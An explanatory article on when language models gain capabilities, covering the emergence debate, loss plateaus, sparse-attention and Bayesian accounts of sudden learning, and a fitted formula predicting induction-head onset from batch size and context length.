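# Controlling when AI models gain capabilities: training order, data mixtures and architecture

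## What a capability transition is and what it would mean to control one

A capability transition is a rapid rise from near-chance to good performance on a skill. It can happen while a single AI model trains, or it can appear as a gap between smaller models that lack the skill and larger ones that have it. Language models go through many of these transitions. For example, for thousands of training steps a model may fail to continue a repeated string of symbols, then become good at it within a small part of the run. The flat stretch before the rise is called a plateau, and the point at which the skill begins to appear, by some stated measure, is called its onset.

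Developers choose a model's training data, the order and proportions of that data, the network's design and the training settings. It is harder to know whether those choices also let them decide when a transition happens and what exactly the model has learned by the end of it.

### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in the network. At the start of training, the parameters have random values that depend on a number called the random seed, so the predictions are useless.

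Training improves them by way of the loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. For one token the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% costs 0.69 and a probability of 90% costs 0.11, so lower is better. An optimiser works out, for every parameter, which small change would reduce the loss, and changes all of them at once. That is one gradient step, or update. Each step uses a batch of text sequences, and each sequence is as long as the context length, the stretch of text the model can use at one time. Hence:

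tokens seen = steps × batch size × context length

Each model in Pythia, a family openly released by the research group EleutherAI, trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or roughly 2.1 million tokens per step. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its parameters at intermediate points in training. Researchers can test these checkpoints, and much of what is known about when models gain skills comes from such tests.

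Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which bring information from some of the earlier tokens to the current position. Heads in different layers can form a circuit, a set of network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The best-studied case involves the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

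The first and longest phase of training, on a broad range of text, is called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on chosen examples and train it with reinforcement learning, in which its own attempts receive rewards.

### Jumps during a run and jumps between sizes

A capability transition can appear on two kinds of graph. One plots a single network's performance against training steps. The other plots performance against model size or total training compute, and each point is a separate model, usually a fully trained one. People often cite evidence about one kind of transition as if it applied directly to the other.

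An abrupt gain during training can also produce an abrupt gain across model sizes. Suppose that models of every size acquire some skill abruptly, and that larger ones do so after fewer steps. If all of them train for the same number of steps, the small models can stop before their jump and the large ones after it. A graph of the finished models' skill against their size then shows a jump at some intermediate size, which reflects when training stopped as much as what a small network can do.

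*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this picture. It examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated string, but some runs of the smaller models still couldn't by the end of training. Among the runs that succeeded, the onset varied a good deal from seed to seed, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

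Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a more general link between pretraining loss and performance. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested checkpoints during training. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on twelve benchmarks, whatever their size, so a small model trained for long can match a large one trained briefly. The result holds for a fixed body of data, a fixed way of splitting text into tokens and a fixed architecture, which are among the things a developer would change to control a transition.

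### The dispute over whether the jumps are real

The modern argument began with jumps in ability between smaller and larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models jumped on the same test only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models of 70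 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues expected that better data could lower these thresholds, which they did not consider fixed properties of the abilities.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a single token right is the exponential of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. But if the answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only when every token is right, the chance of a point is roughly p to the tenth power.

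| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.95 per token is a modest improvement, and it multiplies the success rate by more than five. At the other end, a model that gets half its tokens right will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of 100 questions will usually record a flat zero. (The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent. They aren't, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.)

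They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer), the jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, even the smallest models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under either exact match or a score that gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability.

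The two groups agreed on some of this. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look like emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the score was still near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the published evidence for emergent abilities, but wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have them.

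Partial-credit scores can also mislead. A model that answers 1,204 when the sum is 5,204 is off by 4,000, but its edit distance from the correct answer is only one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task in which edit distance improves with model size at first, then levels off, and correlates only weakly with getting the word right. A smooth score that doesn't track a skill is of little help in forecasting that skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but climbs steadily under a finer one.

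More important for control, the ten-token argument assumes a smooth loss and shows how a harsh score can make smooth improvement look abrupt. It doesn't apply where the loss itself jumps. The relevant evidence is therefore about loss, or a closely related measure.

Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that a Pythia model gave to a single correct token, rather than a multi-token answer, and saw it stay very small and then rise sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. This suggests an abrupt transition, but probability is a curved function of loss. A probability that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1 looks flat and then steep on a graph, although the loss has fallen by the same amount each time. Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a small one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The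 loss itself stayed flat for long periods between drops, and each drop occurred when the network learned the rule for one output bit.

Du and colleagues found something similar in larger models. On two exams (MMLU and a Chinese exam) and two sets of mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. For the exams, they also found the rise when they measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is a measure of squared error in the predicted probabilities. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but Du and colleagues don't count this as progress on the task. It isn't necessarily progress, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong options.

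*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of the jumps between sizes. Researchers normally train one model per size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters: runs that had learned to add long numbers and runs that had not. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. With only one run per size, performance would seem to jump wherever one size's run happened to fall in the lower cluster and the next size's run in the upper. The clusters also appeared under an error measure based on the loss, so harsh scoring did not create them.

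Capabilities can change suddenly even when developers see a smooth loss curve, because the curve averages over many predictions, and small drops at different times add up to a gentle slope. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss into components and finds sudden changes tied to particular grammatical constructions, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a first clause, where the total loss looks smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary.

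The 2023 critique therefore seems right about many of the published curves across model sizes, but wrong as a general account of sudden learning. It also encouraged the hope that better scoring methods would make skills predictable, which has not worked out so well. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the critique, followed multiple-choice scores through each stage of their calculation. On one science exam, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% once the calculation compared the right answer with the wrong options on offer. A model's score also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong options, and that fluctuates. Switching to the Brier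 score did not restore the relationship.

### Four things to control, and two reasons to try

In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues listed the questions that emergent abilities had raised about what controls which abilities appear and when, and how developers could make wanted abilities appear sooner and prevent unwanted ones. These questions mix several kinds of control, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

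The most obvious property of a transition is its onset, which is when performance starts to rise. Another is its sharpness, which is how steeply performance then rises. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measured both for induction heads. Changing the batch size moved the onset with no clear effect on sharpness, while changing how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens altered the sharpness with no clear effect on onset.

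Training choices can also affect whether the model learns the skill at all. Zhao and colleagues took a small pretrained model, reset part of it at random 80 times, and retrained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most versions never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, but with more than 20%, all of them did. A plot of one run at 5% would look like a very long plateau, and the model might learn the skill later or might never learn it.

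Finally, a model can learn different solutions to the same problem. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?"), using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. They could tell which rule a model had learned only by testing it on new kinds of sentence. With some data mixtures, some runs learned the grammatical rule and others the word-order rule, though they differed only in their random seed. Both groups learned to form questions, so we can't infer which rule a model uses from when it gained that ability.

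People want this control for two reasons. The first is that training runs can cost millions of dollars (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*). Developers mostly monitor these runs through the overall loss, which does not show which skills the model has learned. If a plateau is avoidable, shortening it saves money.

The second is fewer surprises for people who test models for dangerous abilities. A test of a half-trained or smaller model is reassuring only if the finished or larger model resembles it, and after a sharp transition it no longer does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that nearly all claimed early-warning signs of such transitions were found by looking back over finished training runs. The survey also found no published system that monitors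 a large training run for an unwanted change, intervenes and then checks the result.

The two aims can conflict. A developer who wants cheap training wants a capability to appear early and has no particular objection to it appearing suddenly. A tester would often prefer that it appear gradually, or late but at a known time, and would prefer that some skills never appear.

### Earlier by which clock?

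Onset can be counted in steps, in tokens or in compute, and a change that makes a skill arrive earlier on one count can make it arrive later on another. Batch size is the simplest case. When batches are small, doubling them halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss and leaves the number of tokens unchanged, as *Power Lines* (2025) explains. The benefit runs out as batches grow. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes the trade-off with a simple curve:

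(S/S₀ − 1) × (E/E₀ − 1) = 1

S is the number of training steps taken, and E is the number of training examples processed. S₀ is the smallest number of steps that could suffice, which requires very large batches, and E₀ is the smallest number of examples that could suffice, which requires very small ones. A run that takes 1.5 times the minimum number of steps must process three times the minimum number of examples. At the critical batch size, both S and E are twice their minimum.

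The same applies to the onset of a particular circuit. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to induction heads, the number of steps before onset is proportional to batch size to the power −0.37, and the number of tokens to batch size to the power 0.63. Quadrupling the batch size therefore makes the heads appear after about 40% fewer steps but about 2.4 times as many tokens. Whether that counts as speeding them up depends on whether the developer is short of time or data.

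Measuring training in compute takes model size into account, since training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads began to form after the same number of tokens in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, so the largest model needed about 140 times as much compute as the smallest to reach that point. Baherwani and colleagues saw larger models succeed at the string-repeating task after fewer steps, but a model twice the size would have to succeed in under half the tokens to use less compute.

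The definition of onset also matters. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed threshold, such as 80% accuracy, with a relative one, a set fraction of the model's own best score. Different models acquired skills in a similar order under the fixed threshold, but not under the relative one. The gap between checkpoints also limits how precisely onset can be measured. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, whereas induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Barez and colleagues describe. Aoyama and colleagues had to exclude OLMo, another openly released model family, because its first saved checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time the heads have probably formed.

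## Why training stalls and then jumps

During a plateau, the optimiser keeps changing the network's parameters even though the loss hardly moves. Shortening the plateau requires knowing what those changes do and which part of the network is delaying the rest. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, for which researchers know the right solution and can measure how close the network is to it. Some of this evidence suggests that attention is the slow part. Other work borrows from Bayesian statistics and treats a jump as a switch between two competing solutions.

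### What happens inside the network

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers. The model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, then writes 16 more. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, less 17 if the sum is 17 or more, so 5, 9, 14 becomes 5, 14, 6. Every batch contained new random sequences, so the model could not memorise its training examples. (This separates the plateau from grokking, a late jump to good performance on unseen examples by a model that has already fitted a fixed training set.)

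An attention map is the set of weights that each output position gives to each earlier position. To solve the task, the head needs a sparse map, in which each output after the first draws on only two inputs.

Early in training, the model learned a partial solution, copying the first number correctly but getting most of the others wrong. Partial solutions also appeared in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the model first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. When reordering a list, it first produced the right items in the wrong order.

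The model also began to repeat itself. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next output. Its internal representations had also collapsed, meaning that the vectors (lists of numbers) it held for different output positions pointed in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. The collapse appeared after the attention layer but not before it.

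Training created both problems, since neither was there at the start. Transformers seem to learn repetition very easily. When Gopalani and Hu changed the task to writing the first input 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single gradient step raised the cosine similarity to about 0.5.

Meanwhile, the attention map was improving. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, this share grew noticeably and the repetition and collapse began to fade, even though the loss barely fell.

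To test whether attention caused the delay, the researchers changed it directly. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the model solved the task sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. Multiplying that attention by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the collapse. When they froze the attention layer and embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) from a finished model and retrained everything else from random values, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead froze the finished model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, or its embeddings without the attention layer.

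This is good evidence that slow learning of attention caused the plateau in this task. The collapse may be only a symptom. On an artificial task in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), which studies an alternative to the standard way of computing gradients, networks trained the standard way stalled for a similar time without fully collapsing.

Gopalani and Hu also looked for the same signs in real language models. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had each model generate eight tokens per question. The average cosine similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and passed 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available,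 and 0.43 at step 600. The signs therefore occur in pretraining, but they fade early and probably can't explain a skill that stalls much later. Nobody intervened on attention in these models, so the causal evidence still comes from the earlier experiments on small models.

### Why attention is slow to start

Gopalani and Hu left open why attention takes so long to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer for heads that must pick out one relevant token among many. At the start of training, a head spreads its attention about evenly. If there are 512 tokens, the relevant one makes up about 1/512 of the head's output, so the parameters that use this output get a very weak signal for learning how to use that token. Until they learn to use it, attending to it more would not reduce the loss, so attention gets no signal.

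They worked this out in a toy model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model has to learn the transformation and also where to look. Two quantities describe its progress: w, the extent to which it has learned the transformation, and a, the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the other tokens' scores. Both start at zero, and at first they follow

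dw/dt = k(1 + a)  and  da/dt = kw,  where k = B / (T√d)

B is the number of times that the relevant token appears in the sequence. At time zero, w grows at the slow rate k and a doesn't grow at all. As w rises, a starts to rise, which speeds up w, and so on. The loss looks flat while this loop builds up and then falls quickly. Solving the equations gives the time needed to remove a fraction ε of the initial loss:

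t ≈ (T√d / 2B) × ln(2εT√d / B)

The table shows the results of this formula with ε = 0.8 beside the plateau lengths implied by a power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to simulations of the toy model. Time here is proportional to the number of training steps if the steps are small.

| Setting | Formula | Fit to simulations |
|---|---|---|
| T = 512, d = 64, B = 1 | 18,000 | 5,600 |
| Sequence half as long (T = 256) | 8,300 | 2,800 |
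| Relevant token appears four times (B = 4) | 3,800 | 1,400 |
| Vectors four times as large (d = 256) | 39,000 | 11,000 |

The formula overstates the plateau about threefold because it holds the strength of the feedback loop at its starting value, but the loop gets stronger as attention shifts. The formula predicts relative changes much more accurately. Halving the sequence length roughly halves the plateau in both columns.

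Repeating a token within a sequence helps because more of the head's initial attention then falls on relevant material. Repetition across sequences helps when the relevant token is, with probability p, the same special one. The model quickly learns what to do with that token, which shifts attention toward the right position and so helps the model learn about all the other tokens. In the toy model, this shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 64 and p = 0.25, the plateau falls to a little under half its length, even when the test data contain no such repetition. The advantage is temporary, though, because the model learns the rarer cases more slowly in the long run.

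Ordinary two-layer transformers followed the same trends with different exponents. Their plateau length grew roughly as d^1.29 and (T/B)^0.80, so halving the sequence length shortened the plateau by about 43%. Zucchet and colleagues mostly used the optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plateau was up to almost a hundred times as long on the hardest versions of the task.

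Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task that requires an induction head. The model sees pairs of tokens followed by one token from an earlier pair, and must supply its partner. The time to emergence grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made emergence take nearly five times as long. They suspect the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to form together, one that looks at the preceding token and one that searches for a match. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives this idea some support. It describes a similar circuit using only the strengths of those two patterns, and finds that the loss is flat where both are near zero and drops sharply where both reach about 1.

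On this task, repetition within a sequence sped up learning by up to four times, and repetition across sequences by up to two. But too much repetition taught the model a different strategy. If the token in question usually appears several times in a sequence, the model can do well by answering with that token's most frequent partner, which fails on data without repetition. A developer who used repetition to teach a skill earlier could therefore teach the model this strategy instead.

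### Flat ground with a shallow way out

A network might stall because it is at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss, or near a saddle point, where the loss surface is almost flat but slopes down in at least one direction. The difference matters for control because random noise in the updates should help a network escape a local minimum.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task in which each string of characters has K possible answers and a short selector determines which one is correct. A transformer with about 600,000 parameters first learned to ignore the selector and give all K answers equal probability. Its loss settled at ln K, or about 3.0 for 20 answers, and stayed there for thousands of steps before dropping to near zero. The plateau's length depended on the number of training examples, not on K. With 10,000 examples in total, it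 lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36. As the number of examples increased, the plateau's length grew slightly more than proportionally.

Measurements of the curvature showed a saddle point, where the downward curvature was at least 500 times weaker than the steepest curvature. More noise made the wait longer. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and raising it also increases the noise. An increase from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the model never learned the task. Most of these results come from one random seed per setting, and waiting times varied widely when Sahasrabudhe repeated runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

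Here too the network was changing before the loss fell. The selector began to affect the model's outputs about halfway through the plateau, and one attention head carried much of its influence. Barez and colleagues write that, in controlled settings, many induction heads develop gradually and their contributions add up, so the loss can drop sharply without a sharp change in any one part. They also describe a broader theory in which training moves from one saddle point to the next and the network learns a more complex solution each time, but they note that the theory's connection to the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

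### The Bayesian account

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts with a Bayesian learner. Such a learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the parameters and updates those probabilities as it sees more examples, rather than moving a single set of parameters step by step. One can then ask which region of settings holds most of the probability after n examples.

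The answer depends on the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the region's share of the probability, up to a constant that is the same for every region. Lower free energy means more probability. For large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss of the best solution in the region, and λ is its local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set. The coefficient describes how the volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the best one changes as ε shrinks. This volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, apart from a less important logarithmic factor. Halving ε divides the volume by about 128 if λ is 7, and by about 360 if λ is 8.5. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many changes to its parameters barely raise the loss.

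The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the other term grows only in proportion to log n. Most of the probability can therefore be on a simple solution with a higher loss when n is small, then shift to a more complex, more accurate solution when n is large.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated such a switch in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network compresses six input features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. It represents each feature as a direction in a plane, and its good solutions are regular polygons. A pentagon represents five features and leaves out the sixth, which leaves three parameters free. A hexagon represents all six and fixes those three parameters, which adds 3/2 to λ. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5.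 The formula's smaller terms also matter at these values of n, and the paper approximates them with constants of 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon.

| Examples (n) | Free energy, pentagon | Free energy, hexagon | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 6 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | even |
| 700 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 6 to 1 for the hexagon |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

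Both free energies change smoothly, but the odds depend exponentially on the difference between them, so the switch is fairly abrupt. Without the constants, the switch would come at about 445 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual Bayesian distribution, they saw it between 600 and 700 examples.

Developers, however, train networks by gradient descent, and the loss landscape stays the same as a training run proceeds. Chen and colleagues hypothesised that every jump in training has an underlying Bayesian switch between the same two solutions, and their results give this some support. When they trained the toy network by SGD, it stalled at losses that matched the known polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose with each drop in loss. Most of the observed jumps had a matching Bayesian switch, and the analysis was inconclusive for two. But not every Bayesian switch appeared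 as a jump in their training runs. They never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the Bayesian calculation heavily favours the hexagon.

There is also some evidence from language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a model with 3 million parameters and divided the run into five stages at the points where λ levelled off. Four of these stages matched changes in what the model had learned. It learned which token tends to follow which up to step 900, then common short phrases up to step 6,500. The two parts of the induction circuit formed in the next two stages, ending at about step 17,000. λ fell while the first part was forming, which is awkward for the theory because λ rises in the standard kind of switch. Hoogland and colleagues describe a full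 explanation as an open problem. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), who use the same theory in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, identify the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as the theory's main gap.

### What a developer could change

Gopalani and Hu's experiments imply that the most direct way to shorten a plateau is to push attention towards the right positions. This requires either knowing those positions in advance or already having a model that has learned the skill, so the method is more useful for finding the cause of a plateau than for training a new model.

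The sparse-attention theory suggests changes to the data that need less knowledge of the solution: shorter sequences, more mentions of the relevant token, or a few examples that recur often. Sahasrabudhe's results are consistent with this, since the plateau was shorter with fewer distinct examples. Sahasrabudhe suggests training on a small subset before the full dataset, but doesn't test this.

In the toy model of sparse attention, a higher learning rate should shorten the plateau as long as training remains stable, because larger steps make the same progress in fewer updates. Sahasrabudhe found that a higher learning rate lengthens the plateau. This difference may arise because the toy model leaves out the noise from training on random batches, but nobody has tested the two predictions on the same task.

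On the Bayesian account, a developer would change how much better one solution is than another. If the training data contained enough extra cases that the hexagon handles and the pentagon doesn't to double the gap in loss, and everything else stayed the same, the switch would come at about 270 examples instead of 601. The theory also covers which solution wins in the end, which the attention theories barely cover. Lee and colleagues found that giving extra weight to repeated patterns made induction heads form faster, and that this worked much better as the circuit was starting to form than earlier.

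But the free-energy formula contains no learning rate and no optimiser. Zucchet and colleagues changed the length of the plateau by a factor of almost a hundred by replacing Adam with SGD. The task and network stayed the same, so each solution's loss and λ did too. The formula might still identify the solutions a network moves between, but a developer could not use it alone to predict when the move will happen.

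## Predicting and shifting the onset of induction heads

Induction heads are probably the easiest circuit to forecast. They form early in training in almost any transformer with at least two layers, and a simple test detects them. Aoyama and colleagues used that test to fit a formula that predicts onset from two settings a developer chooses before training. Induction heads matter because they are one way for a model to do in-context learning, which means using information in its input without changing its parameters. That ability depends heavily on the training data, and in some experiments it fades after the model has gained it.

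### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions Ada Quill and later mentions "Ada" again. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "Quill". The first, called a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The model's representation of "Quill" then includes the fact that "Ada" came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head attends from the second "Ada" to any token that came just after an earlier "Ada", in this case "Quill", and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works for names that never appeared in the training data.

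One layer isn't normally enough for this circuit. Without the first head, the representation of "Quill" contains nothing about "Ada", so the later "Ada" has nothing to match. Barez and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which researchers changed the attention calculation so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it. One-layer models then gained an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is better evidence that the circuit produces the ability than removing a head from a finished model, which shows only that the finished model uses that head.

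Researchers usually test for induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They give the model a random sequence of tokens, typically 50, followed by an exact copy. At each token in the copy, an induction head should attend to whatever followed that token the first time. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct position, so a perfect head scores 1. Because the sequence is random, remembering common phrases doesn't help. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.011.

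A head can attend to the right token without copying it, and the score doesn't measure copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces circuits back to training examples, found that a measure of matching alone was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction heads than one that also covered copying. A high-scoring head may also contribute less than its score suggests. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top head clearly reduced in-context copying in three models but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward part of the same layer had about as large an effect, or larger.

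### A formula for onset

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens, and tested 30 checkpoints per model. To locate the onset, they fitted three connected straight lines to the graph of the best head's score (for the flat start, the rise and the levelling off) and took the point where the first line meets the second. With six Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters added, they had 35 onsets, to which they fitted this formula:

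U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of steps before onset, B is the batch size in sequences, and C is the context length in tokens. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000.

With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the formula gives an onset of induction heads at about 2,800 steps, or about 46 million tokens at 16,384 tokens per step. Doubling the batch size to 32 reduces the number of steps before onset to about 2,170 but increases the number of tokens to about 71 million.

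For six of the settings, they also trained models with two more random seeds. The table compares the onset predicted by the formula with the average onset in those runs.

| Batch size | Context length | Steps by the formula | Steps measured | Tokens measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
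| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula comes within about a third of the measured onset except at the longest context, where the heads formed almost 60% later than predicted. It also underestimates the effect of raising the batch size from 16 to 128, which cut the number of steps by 70% rather than the predicted 54%, but overestimates the effect of going from 128 to 512, which cut it by 16% rather than 40%. Larger batches seem to stop helping at some point, as the idea of a critical batch size suggests.

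The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts are the number of steps multiplied by batch size (B) and context length (C). The product of B and C is known and ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so even a poor forecast of the number of steps could produce a high correlation. As a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of steps for the other seven. Across five such splits, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

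Model size made no detectable difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and a model ten times as large might need from 26% fewer steps to 33% more. Every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, so it is unclear how well the formula works for large models with other settings.

The choice of measure matters more than any of this. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second version of the formula to the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs. This accuracy rises later because it counts only the model's top prediction. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the second version predicts onset at about 9,200 steps instead of 2,800. The later figure is the one to use for predicting when a model will start copying correctly, rather than when a head will start attending to the right place.

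Forming induction heads sooner doesn't necessarily produce a better model. With the data fixed at a billion tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 reduced both the number of steps before onset and the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose, probably because the model took too few steps overall.

### Shifting the onset and changing the slope

Aoyama and colleagues call a change in when induction heads appear "shifting" and a change in how steeply their scores rise "slanting". Changing the batch size only shifted the onset, but with longer contexts the heads appeared after fewer steps and their scores also rose more steeply. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens.

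Longer passages contain more repeated pairs of tokens, which might explain the steeper rise. To test this, the researchers cut ordinary text into passages and varied the share of passages with at least one repeated pair, while keeping batch size and context length fixed. More repetition gave a steeper rise and stronger induction heads. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

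Induction heads may form earlier when the data has more repetition, but the effect was not statistically significant. The correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, and the experiment covered too few settings for a correlation of that size to be significant.

### How much repetition the heads need

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the minimum by training 60 models on artificial 64-token passages sampled from the word-pair statistics of real web text. This let them set two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as the first time. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four (the second A and the second E) are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

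Heads formed above a boundary that is roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

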